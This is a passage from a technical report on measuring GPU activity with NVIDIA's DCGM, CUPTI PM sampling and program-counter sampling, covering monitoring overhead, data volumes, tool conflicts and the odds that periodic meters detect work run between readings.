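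In NVIDIA's A100 example, discussed earlier, DCGM reports one reading per second. The first nonzero values of graphics engine activity and tensor activity are 0.552 and 0.527, before they settle at about 0.97 and 0.93. An interval average should produce lower first values like these when the load begins partway through a second. Each is about 57% of its later level, so the load must have covered about 57% of that second. The agreement between the two metrics also suggests that DCGM measured them over the same interval.

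The program also reports its arithmetic rate, about 253 trillion operations per second in this example. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion for this type of number, so the chip reached 81% of its rated speed while its tensor cores were active for 93% of the cycles. A clock about 13% below its maximum would explain the difference, and GPUs often slow down under heavy load to stay within their power limit. If that is the reason, the tensor reading was correct, but multiplying it by the rated speed would overestimate the arithmetic rate by about 15%.

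A second example shows how DCGM averages over parts of the chip. An A100 can be split into separate instances for different users, and NVIDIA creates two with 42 SMs each, out of the 98 available to instances. Under load, each instance is 98.6% active, but the GPU as a whole shows 84.5%. The 14 unassigned SMs count as idle, so the two instances contribute 85.7% of the available SMs and the expected average is $0.857 \times 0.986 = 0.845$.

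These steady examples cannot show errors caused by changes in load. An operator could test for such errors by running dcgmproftester for 20 seconds of every minute. GPU utilization, as a share of time, should average 33%. If the clock is 1,980 MHz under load and drops to 345 MHz as soon as the load stops, SM utilization should be close to 74%. If the stored one-minute values instead jump between zero and nearly 100%, the database is probably storing averages over much shorter intervals and losing the rest.

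## Sampling counters inside a running kernel

DCGM's shortest interval for counter metrics is 100 ms, and many AI kernels finish within a fraction of a millisecond. DCGM therefore can't distinguish a 150-microsecond kernel that uses the tensor cores only in its second half from one that keeps them half busy throughout. Telling them apart requires many readings within one kernel, which NVIDIA's performance monitor (PM) sampling provides. A trigger inside the GPU makes the chip write out its counters at a fixed interval while the kernel runs, as often as once a microsecond on many recent GPUs.

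PM sampling works on Turing (2018) and later GPU generations. Nsight Compute uses it to draw timelines, and NVIDIA added it to CUPTI in CUDA toolkit 12.6 so that other developers' tools could use it.

### From trigger to timeline

A program that uses CUPTI for PM sampling goes through these steps:

1. It names the metrics it wants and builds a configuration image for them, as in any other counter collection.
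2. It sets the interval, the type of trigger and the size of the buffer, and starts sampling.
3. At each trigger, the GPU writes a record of the counts to what NVIDIA calls the hardware buffer.
4. The program asks CUPTI to decode the buffer into a list of samples, each with a start time and an end time.
5. CUPTI computes the metrics for each sample. NVIDIA warns that this is expensive, so a program can save the decoded data and do the computation later.

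Each sample covers its whole interval, so a PM sampling timeline is effectively a series of averages over very short intervals.

According to NVIDIA's *CUPTI PM Sampling API*, the trigger can follow either of two clocks. One is the GPU's system clock, whose frequency varies, so the same number of cycles can take different amounts of time. On Turing GPUs and the A100, which support only this clock, the shortest interval in Nsight Compute is 20,000 cycles, which is 13 microseconds at 1.5 GHz but 58 microseconds at 345 MHz. The other clock runs at a fixed frequency and counts nanoseconds. It is available on other Ampere chips and all later generations, with a minimum interval of 1,000 nanoseconds, or more on some chips.

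CUPTI's Python version has these defaults, listed in NVIDIA's *cupti.pm_sampling*:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed-frequency time |
| Interval | 10,000 (nanoseconds with this trigger, cycles with the other) |
| Hardware buffer | 536,870,912 bytes (512 MiB) |
| When the buffer is full | Keep the oldest records |
| Most samples per decoding call | 10,000 |

The interval's unit depends on the trigger, so it is easy to set the wrong value. On an A100, a developer has to switch to the clock trigger, and the default of 10,000 then means 10,000 cycles. This is half the minimum NVIDIA gives for that chip in Nsight Compute.

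### When the buffer fills

If the buffer holds $M$ bytes, each sample takes $S$ bytes and the interval is $\Delta$, the buffer fills after

$$T_{\text{fill}} = \frac{M}{S}\,\Delta$$

NVIDIA's documentation of these settings does not give $S$. It must grow with the number of events and the number of units, because Wang and colleagues recovered a separate value for every unit in this mode. Assuming 8 bytes per value, four events on the 456 sub-partitions of a PCIe H100 take 14.6 KB, so 16 KiB is a plausible size for a full sample, and a request that involves few units might need only 1 KiB. With the default buffer, the fill times would be:

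| Interval | 1 KiB per sample | 16 KiB per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 0.5 s | 0.03 s |
| 10 µs | 5.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 10 ms | 87 min | 5.5 min |

When the buffer fills in keep-oldest mode, it keeps the beginning of the run and CUPTI reports an overflow error. In keep-latest mode, which Turing GPUs lack, newer records replace the oldest ones. This mode is useful for seeing what led up to a slowdown. Both modes lose part of the run, so a total computed from the remaining samples would be too low.

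To prevent overflow, NVIDIA's *CUpti_PmSampling_DecodeData_Params* recommends allowing more samples in the buffer or reducing the sampling interval. Reducing the interval seems backwards, since a shorter interval fills the buffer sooner. NVIDIA presumably means sampling less often.

A program can also decode the buffer repeatedly while sampling continues, waiting no longer than roughly the fill time between calls. At the default settings, each call returns at most 10,000 samples, or 100 ms of data, so the program would need to make at least ten calls a second to keep up.

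The connection between the counters and the buffer can also be a bottleneck. If the hardware cannot send records fast enough, it merges samples, and Nsight Compute reports how many were merged. Merging presumably preserves the counts and loses only detail, so it is much less harmful than an overflow.

### One timeline from several passes

PM sampling adds no counter registers. NVIDIA still groups the counters into domains, as on older chips, and each domain can collect only a few at once. Some counters are available through more than one domain, which gives the tool some choice of which domain to use. The L1 cache throughput metric, for instance, needs one particular SM domain plus either of two others.

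CUPTI rejects PM sampling requests that need more than one pass, but Nsight Compute accepts them as long as each metric fits into a single pass. It replays the kernel, records a timeline of different metrics in each pass, and draws all the timelines on one time axis. In its warp states section, for example, groups of stall reasons come from separate passes.

Timelines from different passes may not line up exactly. Suppose 48 warps on an SM wait for memory until 50 microseconds into a kernel, then all wait at a barrier. One pass counts the warps waiting for memory and another counts those at the barrier. If the warps reach the barrier 2 microseconds sooner in the second pass, the combined timeline shows 96 waiting warps for those 2 microseconds. If they reach it 2 microseconds later, the timeline shows no waiting warps for that long. NVIDIA's guide includes a real chart with this fault, in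 which the total number of warps peaks several times when it should be constant.

When metrics should add up to a constant, a varying total reveals the misalignment, but most pairs of metrics have no such check. An engineer who sees DRAM traffic rise just before tensor activity falls may conclude that the tensor cores ran out of data, but if the two series come from different passes and one is off by 2 microseconds, the real order could be the reverse. Nsight Compute also records when the profiled program was active on the GPU, which helps to align the passes, but this record is not available in some configurations, including GPUs split into separate instances.

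Single-pass sets of metrics avoid the problem. They also require the kernel to run only once, so PM sampling can observe live work. Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, sampled live work this way on the GB10, a desktop chip whose GPU has no memory of its own and uses the CPU's. Their program reads five L2 counters every 10 ms and does not need to be part of the application it measures.

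The researchers first moved known amounts of data, 2 or 4 GiB at a time. The counters agreed with the true amounts within 0.28% on one machine and 0.005% on another. The first machine was running a desktop, whose screen updates also read memory, and the researchers could subtract that traffic only approximately. When the GPU was mostly idle, the median sample lasted 22 ms instead of the requested 10 ms, but the totals were unaffected because each sample still covered its whole interval.

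They then observed a server running Mistral 7B, a language model, without modifying it. Reads and writes totaled 125 GB/s during the 0.40 seconds the server spent processing the prompt, and 226 GB/s while it generated the answer. Each generated token required 13.47 GiB of reads, close to the 13.45 GiB expected from the sizes of the model and its stored context. A one-second average starting with the prompt would have been about 186 GB/s, which matches the rate in neither phase.

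Collecting in a single pass limits the choice of counters. Panigrahy and colleagues wanted to separate traffic to GPU buffers from traffic to CPU buffers. Nsight Compute can collect the counters for this by replay, but they were not available with PM sampling.

### Sampling where the warps are

PM sampling shows when something happened on the chip, but not which code was responsible. For that, NVIDIA's tools have program-counter sampling, which Nsight Compute calls warp sampling. A program counter holds the address of the instruction a warp has reached and, despite its name, does not count events. At a fixed interval, a sampler in each SM picks one active warp and records its program counter and its state, such as "waiting for data from memory", "waiting at a barrier" or "ready, but the scheduler chose another warp". Nsight Compute uses the shortest interval the device allows, which can be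 32 cycles on a small GPU and 2,048 on a large one.

NVIDIA's documents differ on how the sampler picks a warp. The Nsight Compute guide describes the choice as random, while the CUPTI guide describes a fixed rotation through the active warps. CUPTI's original interface for this method makes kernels run one at a time. A newer interface, introduced with CUDA 11.3, lets them overlap and has less overhead.

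The result is a table of instructions with the number of samples at each one, broken down by stall reason. A separate set of counts includes only samples from cycles in which the scheduler issued nothing. These are usually more informative, because a stalled warp adds no time if another warp can use the cycle. Neither set shows when the samples were taken, so a thousand samples at one instruction could come from a single long wait at the end of the kernel or from short waits throughout.

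Unlike PM samples, these are true point readings, so they are subject to sampling error. If a fraction $p$ of the warps' time is spent at an instruction and the sampler takes $n$ independent samples, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

On a GPU with 114 SMs at 1.5 GHz, sampling every 2,048 cycles yields about 83,500 samples per millisecond if the kernel keeps every SM occupied. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for instructions that account for 30% and 1% of the time.

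| Kernel duration | Samples | Error at 30% | Error at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 83,500 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 38 µs | 3,170 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 5 µs | 420 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

In the 5-microsecond kernel, the 1% instruction would get about four samples, give or take two. That is too few to rank it against its neighbors. Combining the samples from 100 launches would cut the relative error to a tenth.

The true errors may be larger, because the samples are not fully independent. If every SM ran the same code in lockstep and all the samplers fired together, the 420 samples would represent fewer than four different moments, and the error at 30% could reach 24 points. A loop that takes exactly 2,048 cycles would be worse still, since every sample would land at the same point in the loop and taking more would not help.

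Short kernels are also a problem for PM sampling, though for a different reason. A 38-microsecond kernel sampled every 10 microseconds fills only two or three samples. The other 18 or 8 microseconds of its work fall into samples at its edges, which also include activity from before or after the kernel. With a 1-microsecond interval, less than 2 microseconds of its work falls into edge samples. A kernel shorter than the interval cannot fill even one sample.

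### Counter timelines in Warpline

*WARPLINE* (Yin, Grover and Zhou, 2026) combines counter timelines with a record of what each warp was doing, and supplies both to AI coding agents that optimize kernels. It inserts small probes into the compiled kernel that record when a warp starts or finishes a step such as loading data, issuing matrix operations or waiting at a barrier. On 35 kernels on the B200, an NVIDIA Blackwell data-center GPU, the probes slowed execution by a median of 1.2% and left a median of 99.9% of the executed instructions unchanged.

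Nsight Compute collects 19 PM sampling series from the kernel without probes, including tensor activity, L2 throughput and six types of stall. These come from separate runs, so Warpline has to align them with the trace. Both sources show how many warps were active over time. The system shifts and stretches the profiler's time axis,

$$t_{\text{trace}} = a + b\,t_{\text{profile}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the two curves of active warps match as closely as possible. It then applies the same shift and stretch to the other series. This can correct for a late start or a slightly slower run, but not for a delay in the middle of one run that the other did not have.

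In one case study, a convolution kernel from the image generator SDXL kept the tensor cores 86% busy on average, but the timeline showed dips to between 55% and 75% that lasted about 2 microseconds and recurred every 17 microseconds. L2 traffic rose during the dips. The agent had already tried two remedies for tensor cores waiting on input, which was the obvious explanation, and neither had made a real difference.

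The trace suggested a different cause. During each dip, nearly all of the 148 thread blocks were writing their results at once, which slowed the issue of new matrix operations. The agent changed the code to spread each block's writes over about 11 microseconds. Tensor activity then stayed at or above 88%, and the running time fell from 154.6 to 151.6 microseconds. The dips disappeared, which is better evidence for the diagnosis than the alignment of the curves alone, because the change tested a prediction.

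The sampling interval was critical because 10-microsecond samples would have made the dips easy to dismiss as noise. If the dips averaged 65%, activity between them must have been about 89%, and 10-microsecond samples would have varied only between roughly 84% and 89%.

Later work on the same kernel exposed a weakness of program-counter sampling. As the kernel ended, the number of warps stalled on memory fences (instructions that wait for earlier memory operations to finish) rose from 0.08 to about 2 per SM. None of the stalled instructions ranked among the most sampled, and the profiler could attribute them only to the line that defines the kernel. The trace showed four rounds of synchronization that the compiler had added. Removing three and relaxing the fourth saved another 2.2 microseconds.

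Each of these changes made the kernel less than 2% faster. Over ten benchmark problems, the same agent reached an average speedup of 7.69 times with Warpline and 6.94 times without it. That comparison covers the trace, counters, summaries and instructions together, so the contribution of the counter timelines is unknown.

### Detail and data volume

Sampling at shorter intervals shows the order and timing of events, which an average over a second or a minute loses. It does not make the total more accurate, because the samples add up to the same count as one longer reading.

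This detail takes up a lot of space. After the software has combined the per-unit counts into one value per metric, a sample of five metrics and two timestamps, at 8 bytes each, takes 56 bytes. One sample every 10 microseconds produces 5.6 MB per second, or 484 GB per day, for one GPU. The 208 H100s at Aachen would produce about 100 TB per day. Storing the same values once a minute, as Wassermann and colleagues did with their GPM metrics, would take 17 MB per day for all 208. The raw records would take 1.6 GB per second for each GPU if a sample takes 16 KiB.

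An operator who added up the samples and discarded them would learn little beyond what GPM already reports for the metrics it covers. PM sampling is more useful for events that GPM does not cover, such as the reasons why warps stall. At Panigrahy and colleagues' interval of 10 ms, a day of five metrics takes about 0.5 GB per GPU, while hourly totals take almost no space. But their method allows only one reader at a time, so a permanent sampler would have to stop whenever an engineer wanted to use PM sampling on the same GPU.

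## The cost of leaving collection on

An engineer usually profiles a program for a few minutes, but a monitor or meter has to run all the time on machines doing useful work. Continuous collection can slow the GPU, use CPU time on the host, fill storage and keep other tools from using the counters.

The overhead depends mainly on whether the software reads counters or records a trace. A counter monitor such as DCGM stores a fixed number of values per interval, however many kernels the GPU ran. A tracing tool writes a record for every kernel launch, typically with the kernel's name, start time and duration, so the trace grows with the number of launches. The trace can show which kernel was slow, but it does not count hardware events. Many published overhead figures are for tracing and would greatly overstate the overhead of reading counters.

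### Slower GPU work

Counting should slow a GPU very little, because the counter registers are separate circuits that count while the SMs work. Reading out the counts could still disturb the work slightly.

The largest published deployment at DCGM's shortest interval, 100 ms, is at Princeton University, where Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) read counters on 319 A100s in 89 nodes for several months in 2024. Their paper, *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, calls the overhead on the GPUs negligible but reports no measurement of it. The university's administrators allowed the tool on a production cluster, but this doesn't rule out a small overhead, because users would hardly have noticed if their jobs had run 0.5% slower.

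A controlled test has to run the same job with collection on and off. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Robroek and Tözün (2023), in *Profiling & Monitoring Deep Learning Training Tasks*, did this on a workstation with four A100s. They trained two image-recognition models, a very small one and ResNet50, for five epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The average epoch times were:

| Tool running | Small model | ResNet50 |
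|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61 s | 37.06 min |
| nvidia-smi | 9.61 s | 37.04 min |
| top | 9.66 s | 37.11 min |
| DCGM | 9.68 s | 37.19 min |
| Nsight Systems | 9.88 s | 39.13 min |
| PyTorch Profiler | 13.65 s | Too much data |

With DCGM, epochs took 0.7% longer for the small model and 0.35% longer for ResNet50. Some of that is probably noise, because epochs also took 0.5% and 0.13% longer with top, a Linux process monitor that does not read the GPU, and ResNet50 trained slightly faster with nvidia-smi than with no tool. DCGM itself therefore probably slowed training by well under 1% in this test, and may not have slowed it at all. The two tracing tools clearly slowed training. Nsight Systems lengthened ResNet50's epochs by 5.6%, and PyTorch Profiler lengthened the small model's by 42%.

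A more recent test supports the same conclusion, although it did not use hardware counters. In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026) collected over 400 metrics from the host every 100 ms, using nvidia-smi for the GPU. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter language model on a two-GPU workstation took about 1% longer with their monitor and 9% longer with Nsight Systems.

No one appears to have published an on/off test of GPM. An operator could run one by switching collection on and off at random during a long training job and comparing the step times. If individual steps vary independently by about 1%, 5,000 steps in each condition would give a standard error of 0.02 percentage points for the difference. At 15 steps a minute, the 10,000 steps would take about 11 hours. This precision would be worthwhile for a large operator, because a 0.35% slowdown across 10,000 GPUs wastes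 the equivalent of 35 GPUs.

### Host processor time

Sheinberg and colleagues did measure the cost to the host. Their tool, a few hundred lines of C, runs separately on each node and does the following:

1. Every 100 ms, it requests the metrics for all the node's GPUs from DCGM, adds processor statistics from Linux, and stores the results in memory. On a node with four GPUs, this takes about 0.8 ms.
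2. After 600 readings, or one minute, it writes them to a database on the node, which takes about 60 ms.
3. About once an hour, it gets a list of jobs from the cluster's scheduler, so that the researchers can later match readings to jobs.

The readings use 0.8% of one processor core and database writes use another 0.1%, for a total of 0.9%. Most of the nodes have 48 cores, and on those the tool uses about 0.02% of the node's processor capacity.

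That figure may leave out DCGM's background work, because it comes from timing the tool's own loop. A process list in a 2025 NVIDIA developer forum thread, *gpu-metrics-devices fails with "Already under profiling"*, shows much higher use on a DGX A100, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs. Over about 13 days, DCGM's host engine used 34% of a core and DCGM Exporter used 43%. The thread does not give the collection interval or the full list of metrics, and both programs were older versions, so this is only one example of what an ordinary installation can use.

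Even at the higher figure, the two programs together used only about 0.8 of the 128 cores in a DGX A100, or 0.6%. Monitoring 10,000 GPUs in such servers would occupy about 960 cores, compared with about 23 at the Princeton rate. The extra processor use should not slow training much unless the monitor competes with the training program for cores, for example during data preparation. The operator of this server had limited the exporter to half a core, which keeps it from taking much time from other programs.

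### A month of readings from Perlmutter

Operators of large clusters often choose much longer intervals than 100 ms. Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, uses a monitoring system called LDMS that reads DCGM every 10 seconds, and users cannot change the interval. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these readings for March 2025. Perlmutter has 1,792 GPU nodes with four A100s each. If all 7,168 GPUs had been in use throughout the month, LDMS would have collected about 1.9 billion readings of each metric.

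The readings identify the node and the GPU but not the job, so the researchers matched them to the scheduler's records by node and time. They then discarded:

- readings that did not belong to any job
- jobs run by staff accounts, which are often tests or maintenance
- jobs shorter than three minutes, which have at most about 18 readings per GPU
- jobs with an average GPU utilization below 1%
- individual readings beyond a physical limit, such as a utilization above 100%.

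Fewer than one record in a million exceeded a physical limit, and the researchers suspect that counter overflow caused those. Checking against physical limits would miss wrong values within the normal range, which multiplexing could produce. The researchers requested FP16, FP32, FP64 and tensor activity together, a combination that DCGM may have to multiplex on an A100.

The final dataset, which excluded short jobs and staff accounts, contained 75,703 jobs, 85% of which used a single node. Jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs had the highest average GPU utilization, at 47–48%. The exclusions make sense for studying typical jobs, but a compute meter would have to count the excluded jobs because they also use the GPUs.

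Matching readings to jobs was a problem at Princeton too. Sheinberg and colleagues collected readings for months but analyzed only the last ten days, because those were the only days for which they knew exactly which GPUs each job had used. An operator who wants to attribute compute to users has to keep the scheduler's records as carefully as the counter data.

The shorter interval at Princeton revealed details that Perlmutter's would miss. In one 16-GPU job, the GPUs were idle for about 1 second in every 7 while they exchanged data. A 10-second average would show them as 80–90% busy and would not show that they stopped completely. Someone who wants to run other work in the gaps needs that detail, but one average per 10 seconds is enough to calculate a total.

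### Tracing every kernel launch

Always-on tracing is harder because of the volume of data. The most detailed recent account comes from Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, who built a tracing system at the Chinese technology company Tencent. It is unrelated to the Argus of Yao and colleagues, which plans profiling runs. Tencent's system had run for more than six months on a production cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. It collects three kinds of data:

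- the name, start time and duration of every kernel, through CUPTI
- the time the GPU spends in each phase of a training step, such as the forward pass or communication
- regular snapshots of which Python functions the host is running.

It does not read hardware counters, so it can show that a kernel took twice as long as usual but not how much arithmetic the kernel did.

The researchers measured the overhead on 8 and 32 GPUs, not on the production cluster. Their test model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. They do not state its total size, but the dimensions they list imply roughly 15 to 23 billion parameters. Over 1,000 training steps, kernel tracing added 1–2% to the step time, and all three kinds of collection together added less than 2%.

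PyTorch Profiler lengthened training steps by 20–44%. It also eventually ran out of memory, because it keeps the whole trace in memory until profiling ends. Nsight Systems did not complete the test on either 8 or 32 GPUs. On 8 GPUs, training produced invalid numbers at the tenth step, and on 32 GPUs it hung while the GPUs were exchanging data. Neither problem occurred without the profiler. The researchers left both tools on for the whole run, which engineers don't normally do, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when profiling only a few steps.

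Tencent's system keeps its overhead low by doing very little inside the training program. CUPTI fills a preallocated buffer, and a separate thread collects it for processing when it is full. Another process on the same host then shortens the trace and computes summaries, such as the median duration of each kernel. If processing falls behind, the system drops records rather than delay training. The researchers have not seen this happen in production. A meter with the same design would still need to report any dropped records, because otherwise its total could be too low without anyone knowing.

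An overhead of 2% on 10,000 GPUs uses as much computing as 200 GPUs provide, but it can be worthwhile. In one Tencent job on 4,096 GPUs, slow steps wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the total. At 2% overhead, tracing would have saved as much GPU time as it used if it had helped engineers recover about 30% of that loss.

*EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud used on about 100,000 GPUs. The system profiles a job only when training slows down, while ordinary monitors, which read the hardware about once a second, stay on all the time. Each profile covers all the job's GPUs for about 20 seconds, recording every function and reading hardware activity at least 10,000 times a second.

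In tests on two production jobs with 3,072 and 3,400 GPUs, profiling did not lengthen training steps, but training then stopped for about 20 seconds while the profiler wrote out its data. The larger job lost about 19 GPU-hours per diagnosis to that pause. Tracing it continuously at 2% overhead would lose 68 GPU-hours every hour.

Profiling on demand works at Alibaba because slowdowns there persist until someone fixes them. It could miss intermittent problems, such as one at Tencent where single training steps occasionally took tens of times longer than normal. Engineers found from the stored trace that the cause was a program compiling GPU code during training. Profiling on demand is also unsuitable for metering total compute, since it records only a tiny part of the work.

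### Storage for 10,000 GPUs

The Princeton tool stores about 1.5 GB a day per node. Each minute it writes about 24,000 rows, or 1 MB, for a node with four GPUs. That comes to ten rows for each GPU at each reading, presumably one per metric, and about 42 bytes per row. For $N$ GPUs with $m$ metrics each, $b$ bytes per value and an interval of $\Delta$ seconds, the daily volume is

$$D = N \times m \times b \times \frac{86{,}400}{\Delta}$$

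Ten metrics from each of 10,000 GPUs take up 3.6 TB a day when read every 100 ms, and 6 GB a day when read every minute. The table compares these volumes with the output of Tencent's tracing system, assuming that each GPU produces as much data per step as in the small test and completes 15 steps a minute.

| Data stored for 10,000 GPUs | Per day | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Counters every minute | 6 GB | 540 GB |
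| Counters every 10 seconds | 36 GB | 3.2 TB |
| Counters every 100 ms | 3.6 TB | 324 TB |
| Summaries from tracing | 4 TB | 364 TB |
| Shortened traces | 96 TB | 8.6 PB |

Data collected once a minute during a 90-day training run would fit on a single ordinary drive. Data collected every 100 ms would fill about 16 drives of 20 TB each, not counting backup copies. The network could easily carry the 100 ms data, because the cluster would produce an average of only 42 MB per second.

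A more compact format would reduce these figures. With 8 bytes per value and one timestamp shared by all ten metrics, a reading takes 88 bytes instead of about 420. The 100 ms data would then take 760 GB a day and the one-minute data 1.3 GB, before compression. An operator could also keep the 100 ms readings for a week to investigate problems, and only one-minute averages or running totals after that.

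### Tools that need the same counters

Always-on collection also makes it harder to use other tools. DCGM and NVIDIA's developer profilers share the counter hardware, and on many GPUs whichever starts second gets an error. Many users get this error without having installed DCGM themselves. In another forum thread, *Question about GPU Operator (DCGM) relation ship*, a user could not run Nsight Compute because NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which sets up GPUs on clusters, starts DCGM and its exporter by default.

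NVIDIA's recommended remedy, pausing DCGM's counter collection, affects every GPU the host engine monitors, not just the one being profiled. If an engineer profiles one GPU in an eight-GPU server for ten minutes, DCGM stores blank values for all eight, so 80 GPU-minutes of counter readings are missing. The missing readings for the profiled GPU probably can't be recovered afterward, because its registers were counting the profiler's events. Only the counter metrics go blank, so the operator still has readings such as power and temperature.

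Software that averages the readings has to leave out the blanks, because counting them as zeros would lower the average, as the false zeros from multiplexing do. Even a correct average doesn't reflect what happened during the pause, so a record of total compute should also include the fraction of the time that the readings cover.

NVIDIA's instructions use a separate command to resume collection after a pause, so a script that crashes before running it could leave a whole server unmonitored. Alibaba Cloud limits this risk by resuming collection automatically after at most 600 seconds, according to its *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* (2025). Users can pause collection from inside their own containers, but must wait 60 seconds after it resumes before pausing it again. The company warns that pauses can cause missed or false alerts and recommends profiling at quiet times. Under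 these limits, a user who wanted to hide activity could still keep collection off for 600 of every 660 seconds.

Stopping DCGM is not always enough. The user in the DGX A100 thread could not collect GPU metrics with Nsight Systems, which reported only that the GPU was "Already under profiling". Someone replied that DCGM was the likely cause, but the error remained after the user stopped the DCGM service. It disappeared only when the user also stopped DCGM Exporter, which was presumably running its own copy of DCGM. About 12 days passed between the first error and the solution. With both programs stopped, DCGM no longer collected temperature, power or any other metric, which a pause would have avoided.

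Conflicts may be less of a problem on newer chips. Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference between GPM and other profiling tools on H100s, and the recent reports of conflicts mostly concern GPUs without GPM. Alibaba Cloud lists four affected models (the T4, the A10, the L20 and one that it identifies only by an internal name) and says that most others have no conflict. The T4, A10 and L20 belong to generations without GPM, as does the A100 in the forum thread. But NVIDIA's current DCGM guide recommends pausing and makes no exception for Hopper, and Wassermann and colleagues mention the lack of interference only as an observation, without describing a test.

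Either tool could miscount without reporting an error. An operator could check for this on an otherwise idle H100 by reading GPM's running total of active SM cycles before and after Nsight Compute profiles one kernel. If the kernel takes ten passes and Nsight Compute reports 1.5 million active cycles per SM, GPM's total should rise by about 15 million per SM, because GPM also counts the replays. The total could rise somewhat more if the profiler runs kernels of its own, but a much smaller rise would mean that GPM had lost counts during profiling.

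## Work done between samples

A GPU can run thousands of short kernels between two readings of a meter that polls once a second. Whether a user could hide work between readings depends on what the meter reads. For DCGM, this varies with the GPU and the metrics the operator requests.

### Which readings can miss work

A point reading misses any work that starts after one reading and ends before the next. Clock speeds and memory in use are point readings on every GPU. Wassermann and colleagues noted that nvidia-smi's ordinary GPU utilization has a similar weakness because it is based on samples.

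A multiplexed counter misses work that runs while another group is being counted. According to NVIDIA, this can happen only on Ampere and older GPUs, and only if the requested metrics cannot be collected together. Another metric may still record the missed work. On a T4, for example, a burst of matrix multiplication missed by the tensor activity metric would still raise graphics engine activity, so the GPU would appear busy with non-tensor work.

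With a running count, a user can't hide work by timing it between samples, as long as the stored record has no gaps between intervals. Averaging can still keep a short burst below an alert threshold. Three seconds of full load in a minute average 5%, which would not trigger an alert set at 10%. But the cycles remain in the total, so a limit on accumulated cycles would eventually catch a user who did this all day.

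| Type of reading | Where it applies | Work between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Point reading | Clock speeds and memory in use on any GPU; in effect, nvidia-smi's ordinary utilization | Can go unseen |
| Average over part of the interval | Power on the A100, and one power option on the H100 | Can go unseen outside the measured part |
| Multiplexed count | DCGM on Ampere and older GPUs, if the requested metrics conflict | Can go unseen in the conflicting metrics |
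| Running count | DCGM on the same GPUs if no metrics conflict; DCGM and GPM on Hopper and newer | Appears in the next difference |

In the first three rows, but not the last, a user can therefore escape a periodic meter by working between its readings. The last row includes an H100 monitored through GPM and a T4 whose operator requests only metrics that can be collected at the same time.

### The chance of seeing work at least once

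Suppose a GPU should be idle, but a user works on it for a share $f$ of the time. A meter takes $n$ point readings at independent random times. Each reading misses the work with probability $1-f$, so the chance that at least one finds it is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

and the number of readings needed for a given chance $P$ is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

If the user works 10% of the time, 44 readings give a 99% chance of detecting the work. That chance depends only on the share of time spent working, so a thousand 1 ms bursts are as easy to detect as a single one-second burst.

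Estimating the total is much harder than finding some of it. Out of those 44 readings, about 4.4 will find work, give or take 2, so the estimated total has a typical error of 45%. In general, by the standard-error formula used earlier for warp sampling, the relative error is

$$\frac{\sigma(\hat{f})}{f} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f\,n}}$$

| Share of time worked | Readings for 99% detection | Readings for a 10% error in the total | Readings for a 1% error |
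|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 44 | 900 | 90,000 |
| 1% | 459 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 99,900 | 9,990,000 |

A meter that takes one reading a second on average would detect the 10% user in under a minute but would need 25 hours to measure the total to within 1%.

*A Short Note on Cheap Fine-grained Time Measurement* (Liedtke, 1995) derives nearly the same rule for operating systems that charge programs for processor time. If $\tau$ is the average time between readings and $t$ is the time the program really used, the relative error is at most about $\sqrt{\tau/t}$. With one reading a second, the error for 10,000 seconds of work (2.8 hours) is at most about 1%, whether the work is spread over a day or a year. Bills are therefore least accurate for the customers who use the least time. Liedtke advised billing a customer who uses one second a month once a year.

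The detection formula also assumes that any reading taken during the work is enough to identify it. This is easy on a GPU that should be idle, where any activity is suspicious. If the GPU does permitted work most of the day, a reading that only shows activity is not enough, and the meter has to distinguish one kind of work from another. If it succeeds with probability $q$, the share $f$ in the formula becomes $qf$, so a meter that identifies the work half the time needs 90 readings instead of 44.

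Taking more readings also produces more false alarms. If 1% of the readings from an innocent GPU look suspicious, an inspector who takes 44 readings has a 36% chance of at least one false alarm. The inspector could look more closely after the first suspicious reading or wait for several, which takes more readings.

### Readings at predictable times

Most monitoring software polls at a fixed interval, and the formula can then fail completely. If readings come exactly one second apart and the work occupies the same 100 ms of every second, either every reading catches the work or none does. If the alignment is accidental, the chance of detection is 10%, even after a million readings. A user who knows the polling schedule can reduce that chance to zero by running the work between readings. Owners often run the polling software themselves, so they could be expected to know the schedule.

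Sampling can miss work by accident. In the Princeton job described earlier, 16 GPUs were idle for about one second in every seven while they exchanged data. A meter that took an instantaneous reading every seven seconds could record them as idle every time, although they were working 86% of the time. If it took readings at random times instead, the chance of three in a row falling in the idle second would be 0.3%.

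Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues (2006) simulated the same effect in a network queue in *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement*. They measured the average delay with imaginary test packets that took up no capacity, and compared several ways of spacing them. When the ordinary traffic arrived at random, every spacing gave the right average, including even spacing. When the ordinary traffic arrived at fixed intervals and the evenly spaced test packets came a whole number of those intervals apart, the evenly spaced packets gave the wrong average, because each one met the queue at the same point in its cycle. All the random spacings still gave the right average.

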